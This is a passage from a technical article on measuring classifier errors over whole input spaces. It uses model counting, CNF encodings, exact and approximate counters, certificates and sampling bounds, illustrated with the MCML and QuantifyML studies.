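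A larger test set from the same source would have given the same 0.39% for Injective, only more precisely. Reweighting the classes wouldn't have helped either, because the error lies within the negatives. The test needed random relations that satisfy the symmetry-breaking conditions. A program can collect these by drawing relations at random and discarding those that don't satisfy the conditions, as long as enough remain. But the developer has to know which population matters, and can't learn that from the test scores.

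### Renamed copies were missing from training and testing

Recall was the only score that barely changed between the test and the count. In the experiments without symmetry breaking, this was because the MCML datasets contained every positive in the space, split between training and testing, so the only new inputs in the count were negatives.

With symmetry breaking, that is no longer so. A relation on six elements can have up to 720 renamed versions, and Alloy's reduced list leaves out most of them. When Usman and colleagues evaluated those trees on the full space, recall fell sharply:

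| Property | Recall on the test set | Recall on the full space |
|---|---|---|
| PartialOrder | 0.9990 | 0.3435 |
| Antisymmetric | 0.9957 | 0.2241 |
| TotalOrder | 1.0000 | 0.4737 |
| Function | 0.9980 | 0.0667 |
| Reflexive | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The PartialOrder tree rejects about two thirds of all partial orders, although renaming the elements of a relation never changes whether it is a partial order. Renaming doesn't affect the tree's check for reflexivity, because it moves diagonal bits only to other places on the diagonal, and the tree checks all of them. Usman and colleagues compare the problem to a digit classifier trained only on upright digits and then given rotated ones.

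In the opposite experiment, they trained trees on datasets that included the renamed versions and evaluated them on the reduced space. Recall stayed above 0.99 for every property. The gap in the data therefore caused the lost recall, and filling it before training largely removes the problem.

No amount of extra test data from the reduced list would have exposed the errors, and neither would a correction for the base rate, because the training and test sets had the same gap. A developer could have found the errors without counting over the whole space, by shuffling the element names in 100 partial orders from the test set. A tree with a recall of about a third would have misclassified most of the shuffled orders. However, that test requires someone to think of renaming, while a count over the full space includes the renamed versions automatically.

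Recall can also fall because the whole-space count uses a different specification from the one used to label the data. In *QuantifyML*, the recall of the Connex tree dropped from 1.0000 on the test set to 0.0625, exactly one sixteenth, on the whole space. A relation is connex if it holds in at least one direction between any two elements. On four elements, 729 relations qualify if this includes each element paired with itself, and 16 times as many, 11,664, qualify if it doesn't. The paper's test scores fit a dataset built from the 729, and its whole-space scores for both the tree and the network fit a count based on the 11,664. The tree had probably learned to find every relation in the stricter class, and was then scored as wrong for rejecting relations that its training data had labelled negative. Its precision of 0.42 is poor under either definition.

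Randomly splitting one collection of data into training and test sets always carries the collection's gaps into both. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured a version of this in data collected over time. A random split mixes old and new records, while a model in use has to predict new records from old ones. On datasets with genuine timestamps, the effect on AUC averaged 0.023. AUC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect was close to zero where the data didn't really change over time.

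Test inputs can also be too similar to the training inputs. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The researchers found that 49% of the examples in the standard benchmark had a close match in the usual training data. A simple program that averaged the answers of the five most similar training examples did about as well as some published neural networks. After the researchers removed the close matches and some redundant training examples, the program did worse. So did two leading models that they retrained, one much more than the other.

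Part of such a drop could come from having less training data. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing a single trained model's accuracy on different groups of test images. On two published benchmarks, accuracy was about 16 and 22 percentage points higher on images with a near-duplicate in the training set than on the rest, while a third showed no clear difference. As with the missing renamed copies, a bigger test set with the same share of duplicates would still have given an inflated score.

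### Equal numbers left too few difficult negatives to learn from

The class mix affected the trees themselves as well as their scores. Usman and colleagues trained trees for Antisymmetric on data with different shares of positives:

| Positives in the training data | Whole-space precision | Test precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.99 |
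| 75% | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The result for equal numbers of positives and negatives matches the experiment with symmetry breaking, so "whole space" here means the reduced space. The reported scores imply that about 2.6% of relations in that space are antisymmetric. Precision rises as the share of positives in the training data approaches that figure, and the closest mix has 1% positives. But the table doesn't include recall, and a tree trained mostly on negatives might gain some of its precision by rejecting more true positives.

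Partial orders on four elements show why training on equal numbers of positives and negatives is a poor choice. A balanced dataset has all 219 positives and 219 of the 65,317 negatives. If the negatives are drawn at random, about 206 fail the diagonal check for reflexivity, so the tree must learn both antisymmetry and transitivity from the other 13. On average, fewer than two of those 13 break only transitivity. If the same 219 positives made up only 1% of the data, there would be 21,681 negatives, including about 1,290 that are reflexive, of which about 170 break only transitivity. The tree would then have far more examples of the negatives it is likely to misclassify.

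Test precision hardly reflects the improvement. If the test sets were balanced, cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision only from 0.98 to 0.998. The test sets can't have been 99% positive, as some training sets were, because a program that accepted everything would then have a precision of 0.99, higher than the tree's 0.98.

Correcting the test scores for the base rate would have revealed part of the problem. For the tree trained on 99% positives, a precision of 0.98 on a balanced test set corresponds to about 0.57 at a base rate of 2.6%. That is still three times the counted precision of 0.19, probably again because the test negatives came from the full space and were easier to reject.

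## How can disagreements be counted without listing every input?

Counting the 16-bit strings that start with 1 doesn't require listing them. Fixing the first bit leaves 15 free, so there are 2^15 = 32,768. Model counters apply similar reasoning to far more complicated conditions. In the MCML experiment without symmetry breaking, Usman and colleagues obtained all four counts for the six-element NonStrictOrder tree in 1.9 seconds. Running the tree on each of the 68.7 billion relations, at a million a second, would take 19 hours.

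### Four counts, four formulas

Let φ be the specification, written as a logical formula that is true for exactly the positive inputs. Let τ be a formula that is true for exactly the inputs the classifier accepts. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", each count is the number of solutions of one formula:

- True positives: φ ∧ τ
- False positives: ¬φ ∧ τ
- False negatives: φ ∧ ¬τ
- True negatives: ¬φ ∧ ¬τ

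A solution to a formula is a setting of all the input bits that makes it true. Every input satisfies exactly one of the four formulas, so their solution counts add up to 2^n for n input bits.

Counting a decision tree's errors often requires only one difficult count. The number of inputs the tree accepts is easy to calculate: with n binary features, a "yes" leaf reached after d checks covers 2^(n−d) inputs, and no two leaves overlap. If the number of positives is also known, as with the 219 partial orders on four elements, then counting the true positives gives the false positives, false negatives and true negatives by subtraction. This works only with exact counts. If a tree accepts a million inputs and 999,000 of them are true positives, a 10% error in estimating the true positives is about 100,000 inputs, far more than the 1,000 false positives.

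### Turning a tree into clauses

Most counters accept only CNF, an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of bits or negated bits. A tree's "yes" region is instead an OR of paths, where each path to a "yes" leaf is an AND of conditions. Multiplying this out into CNF can make the formula enormous. Ten paths with five conditions each would give 5^10 clauses, or almost ten million, before any simplification.

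MCML avoids this by using the paths to the other label. Every input follows exactly one path, so the tree accepts an input if and only if it follows none of the "no" paths. An input does not follow a path when at least one of the path's conditions fails, and "at least one fails" is already a clause. So τ is an AND with one clause for each "no" leaf, and ¬τ is an AND with one clause for each "yes" leaf. Together, the two formulas have as many clauses as the tree has leaves, and no clause has more literals than there are input bits.

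The specification can also be written as clauses once the number of elements is fixed. For partial orders on four elements, reflexivity takes four clauses, one for each diagonal bit. Antisymmetry takes six, one for each pair of different elements. Transitivity takes 24, one for each ordered triple of different elements, since reflexivity covers the remaining cases. These 34 short clauses describe all 219 partial orders among the 65,536 strings.

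### An example with eight inputs

Suppose each input has three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and the correct label is "yes" when at least two of them are 1. A tree first checks x1 and answers "no" if x1 is 0. Otherwise it answers "yes" if x2 is 1 and "no" if x2 is 0, without ever checking x3.

Its "no" paths are "x1 is 0" and "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0", and its only "yes" path is "x1 is 1 and x2 is 1". Negating the paths gives the tree's two formulas, with ∨ for "or":

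- φ = (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3)
- ¬φ = (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ ¬x3)
- τ = x1 ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2)
- ¬τ = (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2)

The formula for φ requires at least one 1 in every pair of bits, which is the same as having at least two 1s in total. Joining the clauses gives the four counts:

| Count | Formula | Solutions (x1 x2 x3) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | φ ∧ τ | 110, 111 | 2 |
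| False positives | ¬φ ∧ τ | none | 0 |
| False negatives | φ ∧ ¬τ | 011, 101 | 2 |
| True negatives | ¬φ ∧ ¬τ | 000, 001, 010, 100 | 4 |

Whole-space accuracy is 6/8, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2.

The unused bit affects the count, since τ has one solution over x1 and x2 alone but two over the three-bit input space. Fichte and Szeider (2026) point out in *count-catcher* that a variable that appears in no clause doubles the count, so the list of variables must be specified along with the formula.

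### How exact counters avoid listing solutions

An exact counter starts by picking a variable and trying both values. In the false-negative formula above, setting x1 to 0 forces x2 and x3 to be 1, which gives the solution 011. Setting x1 to 1 forces x2 to be 0 and then x3 to be 1, which gives 101, for a total of 2 solutions.

Branching alone would be little better than listing every input. The counter saves work when a branch satisfies all its clauses early. If k variables are still unset, it adds 2^k to the count without branching further. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the counter identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination.

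The counter saves more work by splitting the formula into parts that share no variables and multiplying the number of solutions for each part. Antisymmetry on four elements splits into six clauses on separate pairs of bits, each with 3 solutions, and the four diagonal bits are free. The counter multiplies these small counts to get 3^6 × 2^4 = 11,664 solutions.

Counters also store the result for each part and reuse it if that part comes up again. For example, in a chain of 100 bits where no two neighbours may both be 0, the clauses are (x1 ∨ x2), (x2 ∨ x3) and so on. Once x2 is set to 1, the rest of the chain is the same problem whatever x1 was. A counter that works along the chain and reuses its results needs only a few hundred steps, although the chain has about 9.3 × 10^20 solutions.

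Some counters save the whole search as a diagram, a step called compilation. At some nodes the diagram branches on a variable, and at others it joins independent parts. It stores repeated parts only once. One pass from the bottom up gives the count, adding at branches and multiplying where parts join. Binary decision diagrams are an older form that checks the variables in a fixed order. A compiled specification can be reused, because fixing some of its bits and recounting takes a single pass. To count the true positives of a new tree, a program could do this for each "yes" leaf and add up the results.

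These methods depend on the formula having some structure. If it never splits and the same parts never recur, the work can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Model counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. It is often hard even when finding one solution is easy. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026) gives the example of formulas with two literals per clause.

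In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-discovered proofs that the worst case takes less time than most theorists had assumed. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that counts the solutions of formulas with three literals per clause in subexponential time, so its running time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero. This refutes the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm does the same for clauses of any fixed length, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

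OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical help with counting a classifier's errors. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. The result doesn't make #P-complete problems easy in theory either, because subexponential time is still far from polynomial time.

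### Estimating a count with random parity constraints

Approximate counters divide the set of solutions into small pieces, count the solutions in one piece and scale up. ApproxMC, which produced most of the MCML figures, divides the set with parity constraints. Each constraint selects every input bit with probability one half and requires the number of 1s among the selected bits to be even or odd, a choice also made at random. About half of all solutions satisfy such a constraint, regardless of which inputs are solutions.

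With m constraints, about one solution in 2^m remains. The counter adds constraints until the remaining solutions, called a cell, are few enough to list with a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions of logical formulas. It multiplies the number of solutions in the cell by 2^m to estimate the total, repeats the process with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

The constraints are simple, but they spread solutions well enough to support a guarantee. Whether one solution falls in the cell is independent of whether any other given solution does, so the variance of the cell's size is no larger than its expected size. A cell expected to hold 43 solutions has a standard deviation of at most about 6.5, or 15%, and taking the median makes a large error unlikely.

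ApproxMC's user chooses two numbers, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The program's answer is then within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025). With the default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, an answer for a true count of 1,000 lies between about 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. This probability comes from the program's random choices, so it doesn't depend on how anyone collected the data.

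The MCML paper reports results from both kinds of counter for equivalence relations on 20 elements, a task with 2^400 possible inputs. The exact counter ProjMC found 10,946 solutions in 351.1 seconds. ApproxMC took 17.8 seconds and returned 11,264, which is 2.9% too high. That estimate equals 44 × 2^8, so ApproxMC could have added eight parity constraints and counted 44 solutions in the resulting cell. The expected size of such a cell is 10,946 / 256, or about 43.

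This example is easier than the size of the input space suggests, because the formula includes symmetry breaking. That leaves only 10,946 solutions, few enough for Alloy to list them all and confirm the exact count. Without symmetry breaking, there are about 52 trillion equivalence relations on 20 elements, and neither counter finished within the 5,000-second limit. Total orders on 13 elements are a better example of what an approximate counter can add. Without symmetry breaking, ProjMC timed out on them, but ApproxMC estimated 5,502,926,848. The true number is 13!, or 6,227,020,800, so the estimate was 12% too low.

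Most of the study's estimates were about this close or closer. The exception is Irreflexive on five elements without symmetry breaking, where the table lists 2,686,976 and the true count is 2^20 = 1,048,576. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In an irreflexive relation, the five diagonal bits are 0 and the other 20 are free, so parity constraints on the input bits must leave either no solutions or a power of two. The reported figure is 41 × 2^16, which is not a power of two. Either the constraints also covered other variables, or the table contains an error.

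Errors in the counts cause errors in the scores. Precision depends on the ratio of true to false positives, so if each count is within a factor of 1.8 of its true value, the ratio is within a factor of 3.24. For the PartialOrder tree with a whole-space precision of 0.0059, the true precision would lie between about 0.002 and 0.019, so the approximation error is far too small to explain the drop in precision.

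To measure accuracy, it is much better to estimate the number of disagreements than the number of correct answers. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and the tolerance is 0.8. Estimating the disagreements would put accuracy between 98.2% and 99.4%, while estimating the correct answers could put it as low as 55%.

### Extra variables can change the count

So far, the variables have all been input bits, but translating a specification into a formula usually adds others that stand for intermediate results. Without them, the formula could be far too long to write out. For example, a relation on 20 elements has only 400 bits, but Alloy's formula for equivalence relations of that size has 18,666 variables and 27,202 clauses.

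The usual way to add extra variables is the Tseitin transformation, which gives each part of a formula its own variable. Usman and colleagues avoided it for their trees because, they write, it can produce a formula with a different model count, or number of solutions. Whether the count changes depends on the version used. The full transformation makes each new variable equivalent to the part it stands for, so once the input bits are set, every extra variable has exactly one possible value and the count stays the same. Some encoders save clauses by writing only one direction of each equivalence, which can change the count.

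Take the formula (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, which has 5 solutions. Introduce y for the part in brackets and replace the formula with (y ∨ x3):

- With a two-way definition, y is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. There are still 5 solutions.
- With a one-way definition, y may be 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, but it is also allowed to be 0 then. The input 111 now has two solutions, one for each value of y, and the total is 6.

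Both versions are satisfiable exactly when the original is, so a SAT solver can use either. A counter must either use the two-way version or do projected counting, which counts only the distinct settings of chosen variables. Both versions have 5 solutions when projected onto x1, x2 and x3.

Extra variables also make it easy to get ¬φ wrong. Negating the finished CNF doesn't work, because a positive input can still have settings of the extra variables that violate a clause. Those settings would count as solutions of the negation, and even projection wouldn't remove the input. The encoder has to negate the specification before translating it. With two-way definitions, this is simple because one variable stands for the whole specification, and the encoder sets it to 1 for φ and to 0 for ¬φ.

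The false-positive count can be harder to compute even with a correct encoding. For the equivalence tree at 20 elements, the MCML table lists a whole-space recall of 0.9997 but no precision or accuracy. Recall needs only the two counts that involve φ, so the missing scores suggest that a count involving ¬φ didn't finish.

### From a C program to a formula

The path-negation method is for trees that check one bit at a time. For other classifiers, Usman and colleagues used *QuantifyML*, which translates the classifier into a C program. A tree becomes nested "if" statements, and a neural network becomes arithmetic. The tool then passes the program to CBMC, a bounded model checker that programmers normally use to search for an input that makes a program break a stated rule within a limited number of steps.

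CBMC follows the possible paths through the program and turns them into equations on fixed-width binary numbers. It then breaks these equations down into operations on single bits and converts those to CNF. The translation adds many extra variables, so *QuantifyML* uses projected counting on the model's inputs.

The method also works for more than two labels. For each label, one formula is true when the model gives that label, and another is true when that label is correct. Combining them as before gives the true and false positives and negatives for that label, with all other labels treated as "no".

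In principle, these steps work for any classifier that can be written as a C program with bounded inputs, but the solutions of the resulting formula may be too hard to count. Counting showed that the translation worked for the relational neural networks, but they had only 16 inputs, so a plain loop over every possible input would have covered just as much.

### What current counters can do

Counters have improved since these studies. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes an annual competition between counters with four tracks, including one for projected counting. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) report that their counter Ganak2 counted the solutions of 1,121 out of 1,600 competition formulas within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier counter. Ganak2 is "probabilistic" because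 it has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. It recognises stored parts by short fingerprints, and two different parts could in principle have the same one.

According to Marquis and colleagues, exact counters are now often faster, while approximate ones do well on projected counting and can give rough estimates for large problems. Approximate counters used to be the obvious choice for large formulas, but the better choice now depends on the application.

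Results on bit-vector formulas, which describe fixed-width binary numbers like those in a C program, still favour approximation. In *CSB* (2026), a new tool counted the solutions of 640 of 661 such formulas in its approximate mode and 418 in its exact mode. An older approximate counter managed 111. These formulas didn't need projection, so the results don't show how well the tool would handle the output of *QuantifyML*.

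Even Ganak2 failed to count about 30% of the competition formulas within an hour. The number of input bits is a poor guide to how hard a formula will be to count. MCML finished all four counts for a tree on 196-bit inputs in under four minutes, while the neural networks in *QuantifyML* caused trouble above 16 bits.

### Checking the counter itself

An exact counter returns a single number, and you can't tell from that number alone whether it is correct. Bugs are still quite common in counters, according to Marquis and colleagues. One known source is combining learned clauses with stored counts for parts of the formula. A clause learned from the whole formula can distort the count for one part, and the counter then saves and reuses the wrong result.

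Certified counting deals with this by producing a proof along with the number. In the format called CPOG, the proof contains a circuit, much like the diagrams from compilation, and evidence that it matches the formula. A separate program, the checker, then verifies three things:

- Every solution of the formula makes the circuit true.
- Every input that makes the circuit true is a solution of the formula.
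- The circuit is safe to count: parts joined by AND share no variables, and the two sides of an OR are never true together.

For the three-bit example, the false-negative circuit is (¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3) ∨ (x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3). Each side of the ∨ has one solution, and both sides can't be true at once because they require different values of x1, so the count is 1 + 1 = 2. The check doesn't depend on the correctness of the search that produced the circuit.

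The checker itself must be correct. Fichte and Szeider found that an unverified checker for the CPOG certificate format reported the wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates, and fixed the bug by changing one line. They also found that the format's verified checker relied on two unproved lemmas, and removed that dependence. Their own tool, count-catcher, turns a certificate into a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It did this for 96 of the 180 formulas from the 2022 competition.

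The certificates can be huge. For one of its largest results, the tool confirmed that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The certificates take up 7.9 terabytes. Checking time is less of an obstacle, since count-catcher's three checks took about a quarter as long as CPOG's verified checker.

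Approximate counters can produce proofs too. The important step is to show that the solver listed every solution in a cell, since a missed solution would lower the estimate. Yang and colleagues found and fixed a subtle bug in their own solver while building such a system.

A certificate proves how many solutions a formula has, but not that the formula describes the intended objects. Users of count-catcher must prove that separately, with what is called an encoding lemma. Someone counting a classifier's errors would need to show that τ matches the program in use and that φ is the intended property. If *QuantifyML* mixed two definitions of connex, as its scores suggest, a certified counter would have returned the same misleading recall.

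### The same count in circuit design

Engineers face a similar problem when they simplify a chip. Image processing, speech processing and wireless communication can tolerate small errors, so a designer may remove some logic gates to save energy. The exact circuit serves as the specification, and the simplified one corresponds to the classifier.

The designer connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a third circuit, called a miter, that outputs 1 when their outputs differ and 0 otherwise. The error rate is the share of inputs for which the miter outputs 1.

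Suppose a circuit adds two 32-bit numbers. A designer simplifies the lowest position by replacing its sum with an OR and dropping its carry. The result is wrong only when both lowest bits are 1, because 1 + 1 then gives 1 instead of 2. The formula for a disagreement reduces to a0 ∧ b0, where a0 and b0 are the two lowest bits. The other 62 bits are free, so 2^62 of the 2^64 inputs give a wrong answer. A counter can compute that number from the formula without trying any inputs. The error rate is 25%, but the answer is never off by more than 1.

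For an adder, the size of an error can matter more than how often errors occur. Designers measure this in several ways, each of which needs a different miter. In a talk summarised by Marquis and colleagues, Vinita Vasudevan said that computing nearly all these measures is a model-counting problem, and that the miter adds much of the difficulty. Engineers have used binary decision diagrams for this, with limited success on larger circuits. Her group is trying methods that divide the circuit into pieces and pass partial results between them.

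## When is random sampling enough, and when is counting needed?

Random sampling is enough when the errors that matter are common in some population of inputs that a tester can sample. A few hundred draws then measure their share to within a few percentage points, however large the input space is. Counting is needed when the errors are too rare to appear in any sample a tester could realistically draw. A better source of samples can reduce the number of tests needed from billions to dozens.

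### How much an error-free sample proves

Testers usually estimate the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), by using the measured error rate for p. When a test finds no errors, this gives a standard error of zero, which says nothing about how large the true error rate could be. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. If a classifier's true error rate is p, the probability of k or fewer errors in n independent tests is

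Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. With any higher error rate, a result as good as the one observed would be even less likely. A tester who uses this method on many test sets will get a bound below the true error rate at most 5% of the time.

When k is 0, only one term is left, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound for n tests with no errors is called the rule of three. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, two to 6.3/n and ten to 17/n.

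The *QuantifyML* tree for partial orders on four elements made no errors on what were probably 21 random negatives. Solving (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 13.3% on its false-positive rate. With that rate and perfect recall, the base-rate formula gives a precision of 2.5%. The perfect test score was therefore compatible with any precision from 2.5% to 100%, and the true value was 10.7%.

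### What rare positives demand

Suppose a developer wants to show that a classifier's precision is at least 0.9, which allows at most one false positive for every nine true positives. If the classifier finds every positive and the base rate π is small, its false-positive rate must be at most about π/9. If the classifier makes no errors on n random negatives, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on that rate, so the developer needs about 27/π random negatives without an error.

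The table shows what this means for partial orders on four to seven elements and total orders on 13. The times again assume a million checks a second.

| Task | Inputs per positive | Error-free negatives needed | Time for the sample | Time to check every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial orders, 4 elements | 299 | 8,080 | 0.01 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Partial orders, 5 elements | 7,931 | 214,000 | 0.2 seconds | 34 seconds |
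| Partial orders, 6 elements | 529,000 | 14.3 million | 14 seconds | 19 hours |
| Partial orders, 7 elements | 92 million | 2.5 billion | 41 minutes | 18 years |
| Total orders, 13 elements | 1.2 × 10^41 | 3.2 × 10^42 | 10^29 years | 2 × 10^37 years |

With four elements, sampling saves so little time that the developer might as well check every input. With six or seven, it saves a lot of time but still needs a sample far larger than most test sets. MCML's dataset for partial orders on six elements had about 130,000 negatives, roughly a hundredth of the number needed. For total orders on 13 elements, plain random sampling is infeasible.

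These numbers are also for a test that allows no errors, which is hard to pass. A classifier with a precision of exactly 90% would make three errors on average in a sample of this size, and would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a precision of about 99.8%.

### Drawing from the inputs the classifier accepts

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are truly positive, so the most direct way to estimate it is to sample only accepted inputs. The calculation then doesn't need the base rate. If 29 accepted inputs drawn at random are all truly positive, the developer can be 95% confident that precision is above 0.9, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. For partial orders on seven elements, those 29 checks replace checks on 2.5 billion random negatives.

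With a decision tree, drawing accepted inputs is easy:

1. List the "yes" leaves and the number of inputs that each one covers.
2. Choose a leaf at random, in proportion to that number.
3. Set the checked bits to the values on the path to that leaf, and fill the remaining bits at random.

For example, if a tree has two "yes" leaves that cover 2,048 and 512 inputs, the program should pick the first leaf 80% of the time, so that every accepted input is equally likely to be drawn. The specification then labels each sampled input. It can be an ordinary program, like the Python function in the first section, so nobody has to translate it into clauses or negate it.

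For the *QuantifyML* tree, a random sample of 100 accepted strings would include about 11 partial orders. Finding 11 would give a 95% interval for precision of 5.6% to 18.8%, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The interval is wide, but it rules out anything near the tree's perfect test score. For the MCML tree on six elements, whose precision was 0.0011, a random sample of 300 accepted strings would probably contain no partial orders. The rule of three would then put precision below 1%.

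A developer who can run the classifier but not inspect it can draw random inputs and keep those it accepts. The MCML tree accepts about one relation in 590, so collecting 300 accepted relations would take about 177,000 draws. This is feasible because the tree accepts far too many relations. A nearly perfect classifier for total orders on 13 elements would accept about one input in 10^41, so random draws would in practice never find one it accepts. Random sampling can therefore expose a classifier that accepts too many inputs, but may be unable to confirm that a classifier is correct.

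Samples from the accepted set don't show which positives the classifier rejects. Measuring recall directly requires a way to draw positives. This is simple for total orders, since shuffling the 13 elements produces each order with equal probability, and a few hundred shuffles are enough for a good estimate. For partial orders on seven elements, a program could draw from a complete list of all 6,129,859 orders. Other properties may need a sampler built on a SAT solver or model counter, and these samplers differ in speed and in how evenly they draw.

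If the number of positives is already known, recall can also be calculated from precision. Multiplying the number of accepted inputs by precision gives the number of true positives, and dividing that by the number of positives gives recall. Any uncertainty in the precision estimate carries over to recall. With the interval above, the *QuantifyML* tree has between 115 and 385 true positives, so its recall is between 53% and 100%.

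A sample also cannot establish that there are no errors. Even if 300 draws from 2,048 accepted strings were all correct, about 20 of the strings could still be wrong by the rule of three. For a decision tree, though, a program may be able to check the whole accepted set. The MCML tree on six elements accepts about 118 million of the 68.7 billion relations, which a program could check in two minutes. That would give the exact numbers of true and false positives, and subtracting the true positives from the 130,023 partial orders would give the number of false negatives. Model counting took 1.9 seconds for the same tree, but a developer without a model counter could still get exact results with a simple loop over the "yes" leaves.

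### Additive and multiplicative error

Sampling has additive error. With 10,000 random inputs, the standard error of an estimated share is at most half a percentage point, whatever the share. For a share of one in a million, the standard error is only 0.001 percentage points, but that is still ten times the share itself. To estimate a rare share p with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about 100/p samples.

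Approximate counters have multiplicative error. The factor of 1 + ε in ApproxMC's guarantee is the same for a set of a thousand solutions and a set of a trillion. Tan and Yang (2024) formalised the algorithm and its guarantee in *Approximate Model Counting*.

MCML's table of counts includes strict and non-strict orders on seven elements. There are 6,129,859 of each among the 2^49 possible relations. ApproxMC estimated 6,422,528 non-strict orders (4.8% too high) and 6,815,744 strict ones (11.2% too high). A random sample of 10,000 relations would almost certainly contain neither kind. If it contained none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 169 billion for each kind, nearly 28,000 times the true number.

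For common events, sampling is better. If half of all inputs have some property, a sample of 10,000 will usually put the share between 49% and 51%. With the default tolerance of 0.8, ApproxMC guarantees only that its estimate will be between 28% and 90%. Its estimates are often much closer than that, and sometimes exact. In ApproxMC's documentation, Soos, Gocht and Meel give an example formula with 20 variables and two clauses, for which the program returns the correct count of 720,896 (11 × 2^16). But a user who doesn't know the correct count can rely only on the guarantee.

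The user can choose a smaller tolerance, ε, but counting then takes more computation. With the default settings, ApproxMC looks for up to 73 solutions in a cell. That limit grows roughly with 1/ε², so a tolerance of 0.01 would raise it to about 100,000. Reducing the failure probability, δ, also takes more computation. Yang and Meel (2025) note in *Rounding meets approximate model counting* that such counters scale reasonably well if δ is large enough.

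### A sample of 63.58% and a count of 99.99%

In a *QuantifyML* experiment on handwritten digits, sampling and counting gave very different results. For the digit 4, a sample of 10,000 inputs gave 63.58%, while the count gave 99.99%. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the true share were 99.99%, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one failure, and this one had 3,642.

An approximate counter could produce the gap while staying within its guaranteed error bounds. Suppose it estimated the number of successful inputs with the default tolerance, and the researchers divided that estimate by the total number of inputs. A result of 99.99% would then mean only that the true share was probably at least 55.6%, which is consistent with 63.58%. In this case the sample would be the better measurement, and the count would not be evidence that sampling had missed anything.

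The conclusion changes if the counter was exact or estimated the failures instead of the successes. With the same tolerance, an estimate of 0.01% failures means the true failure rate is between about 0.006% and 0.018%. A sample with 36% failures must then have come from a different set of inputs, unless one of the programs had a bug. Running the model on 100 inputs drawn uniformly from the counted set could decide between these explanations. A true success rate of 99.99% would almost always produce 100 successes, while 63.58% would produce about 64.

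An approximate count of the successes is also too imprecise to distinguish 99.99% from 100%, so a result of 99.99% doesn't prove that a failure exists. An exact count could prove it, and so could a single failing input, which a SAT solver can look for without counting.

Sampling can also reveal a wrong count. In MCML's table, the incorrect count of irreflexive relations on five elements amounts to 8% of the space, but the true share is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A random sample of a thousand relations would contain about 31 irreflexive ones, with a standard deviation of 5.5, not the 80 expected from the listed count. This test takes well under a second and would have revealed the error.

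This kind of check is worthwhile because counters can fail on very simple formulas. In *TestMC*, Usman, Wang and Khurshid (2020) ran four counters on millions of small formulas and some large ones from software design, and found bugs in three. When they gave Ganak the clause (x1 ∨ x2) and asked it to count only the distinct values of x1, it returned 3 instead of 2. Its developers corrected it after the bug report. dSharp reported one solution to x1 ∧ ¬x1, which has none. The tests found no bugs in the fourth counter, ApproxMC.

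### Sampling with a formal guarantee

Large neural networks are usually too complicated to turn into a formula whose solutions can be counted, but they are easy to run on random inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that uses this kind of sampling and has a proved guarantee. The user chooses a property, a threshold θ, a margin η and a failure probability δ. If the share of inputs with the property is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is above θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share is between θ and θ + η, it may return either result.

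The obvious method estimates the share to within η/2 and compares it with the threshold θ. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the bound that Baluta and colleagues use requires over 55 million samples. For an image classifier that takes 70.9 milliseconds per input, these would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. But if the true share is 0.3, PROVERO can return "no" after 4,246 samples, which would take about five minutes.

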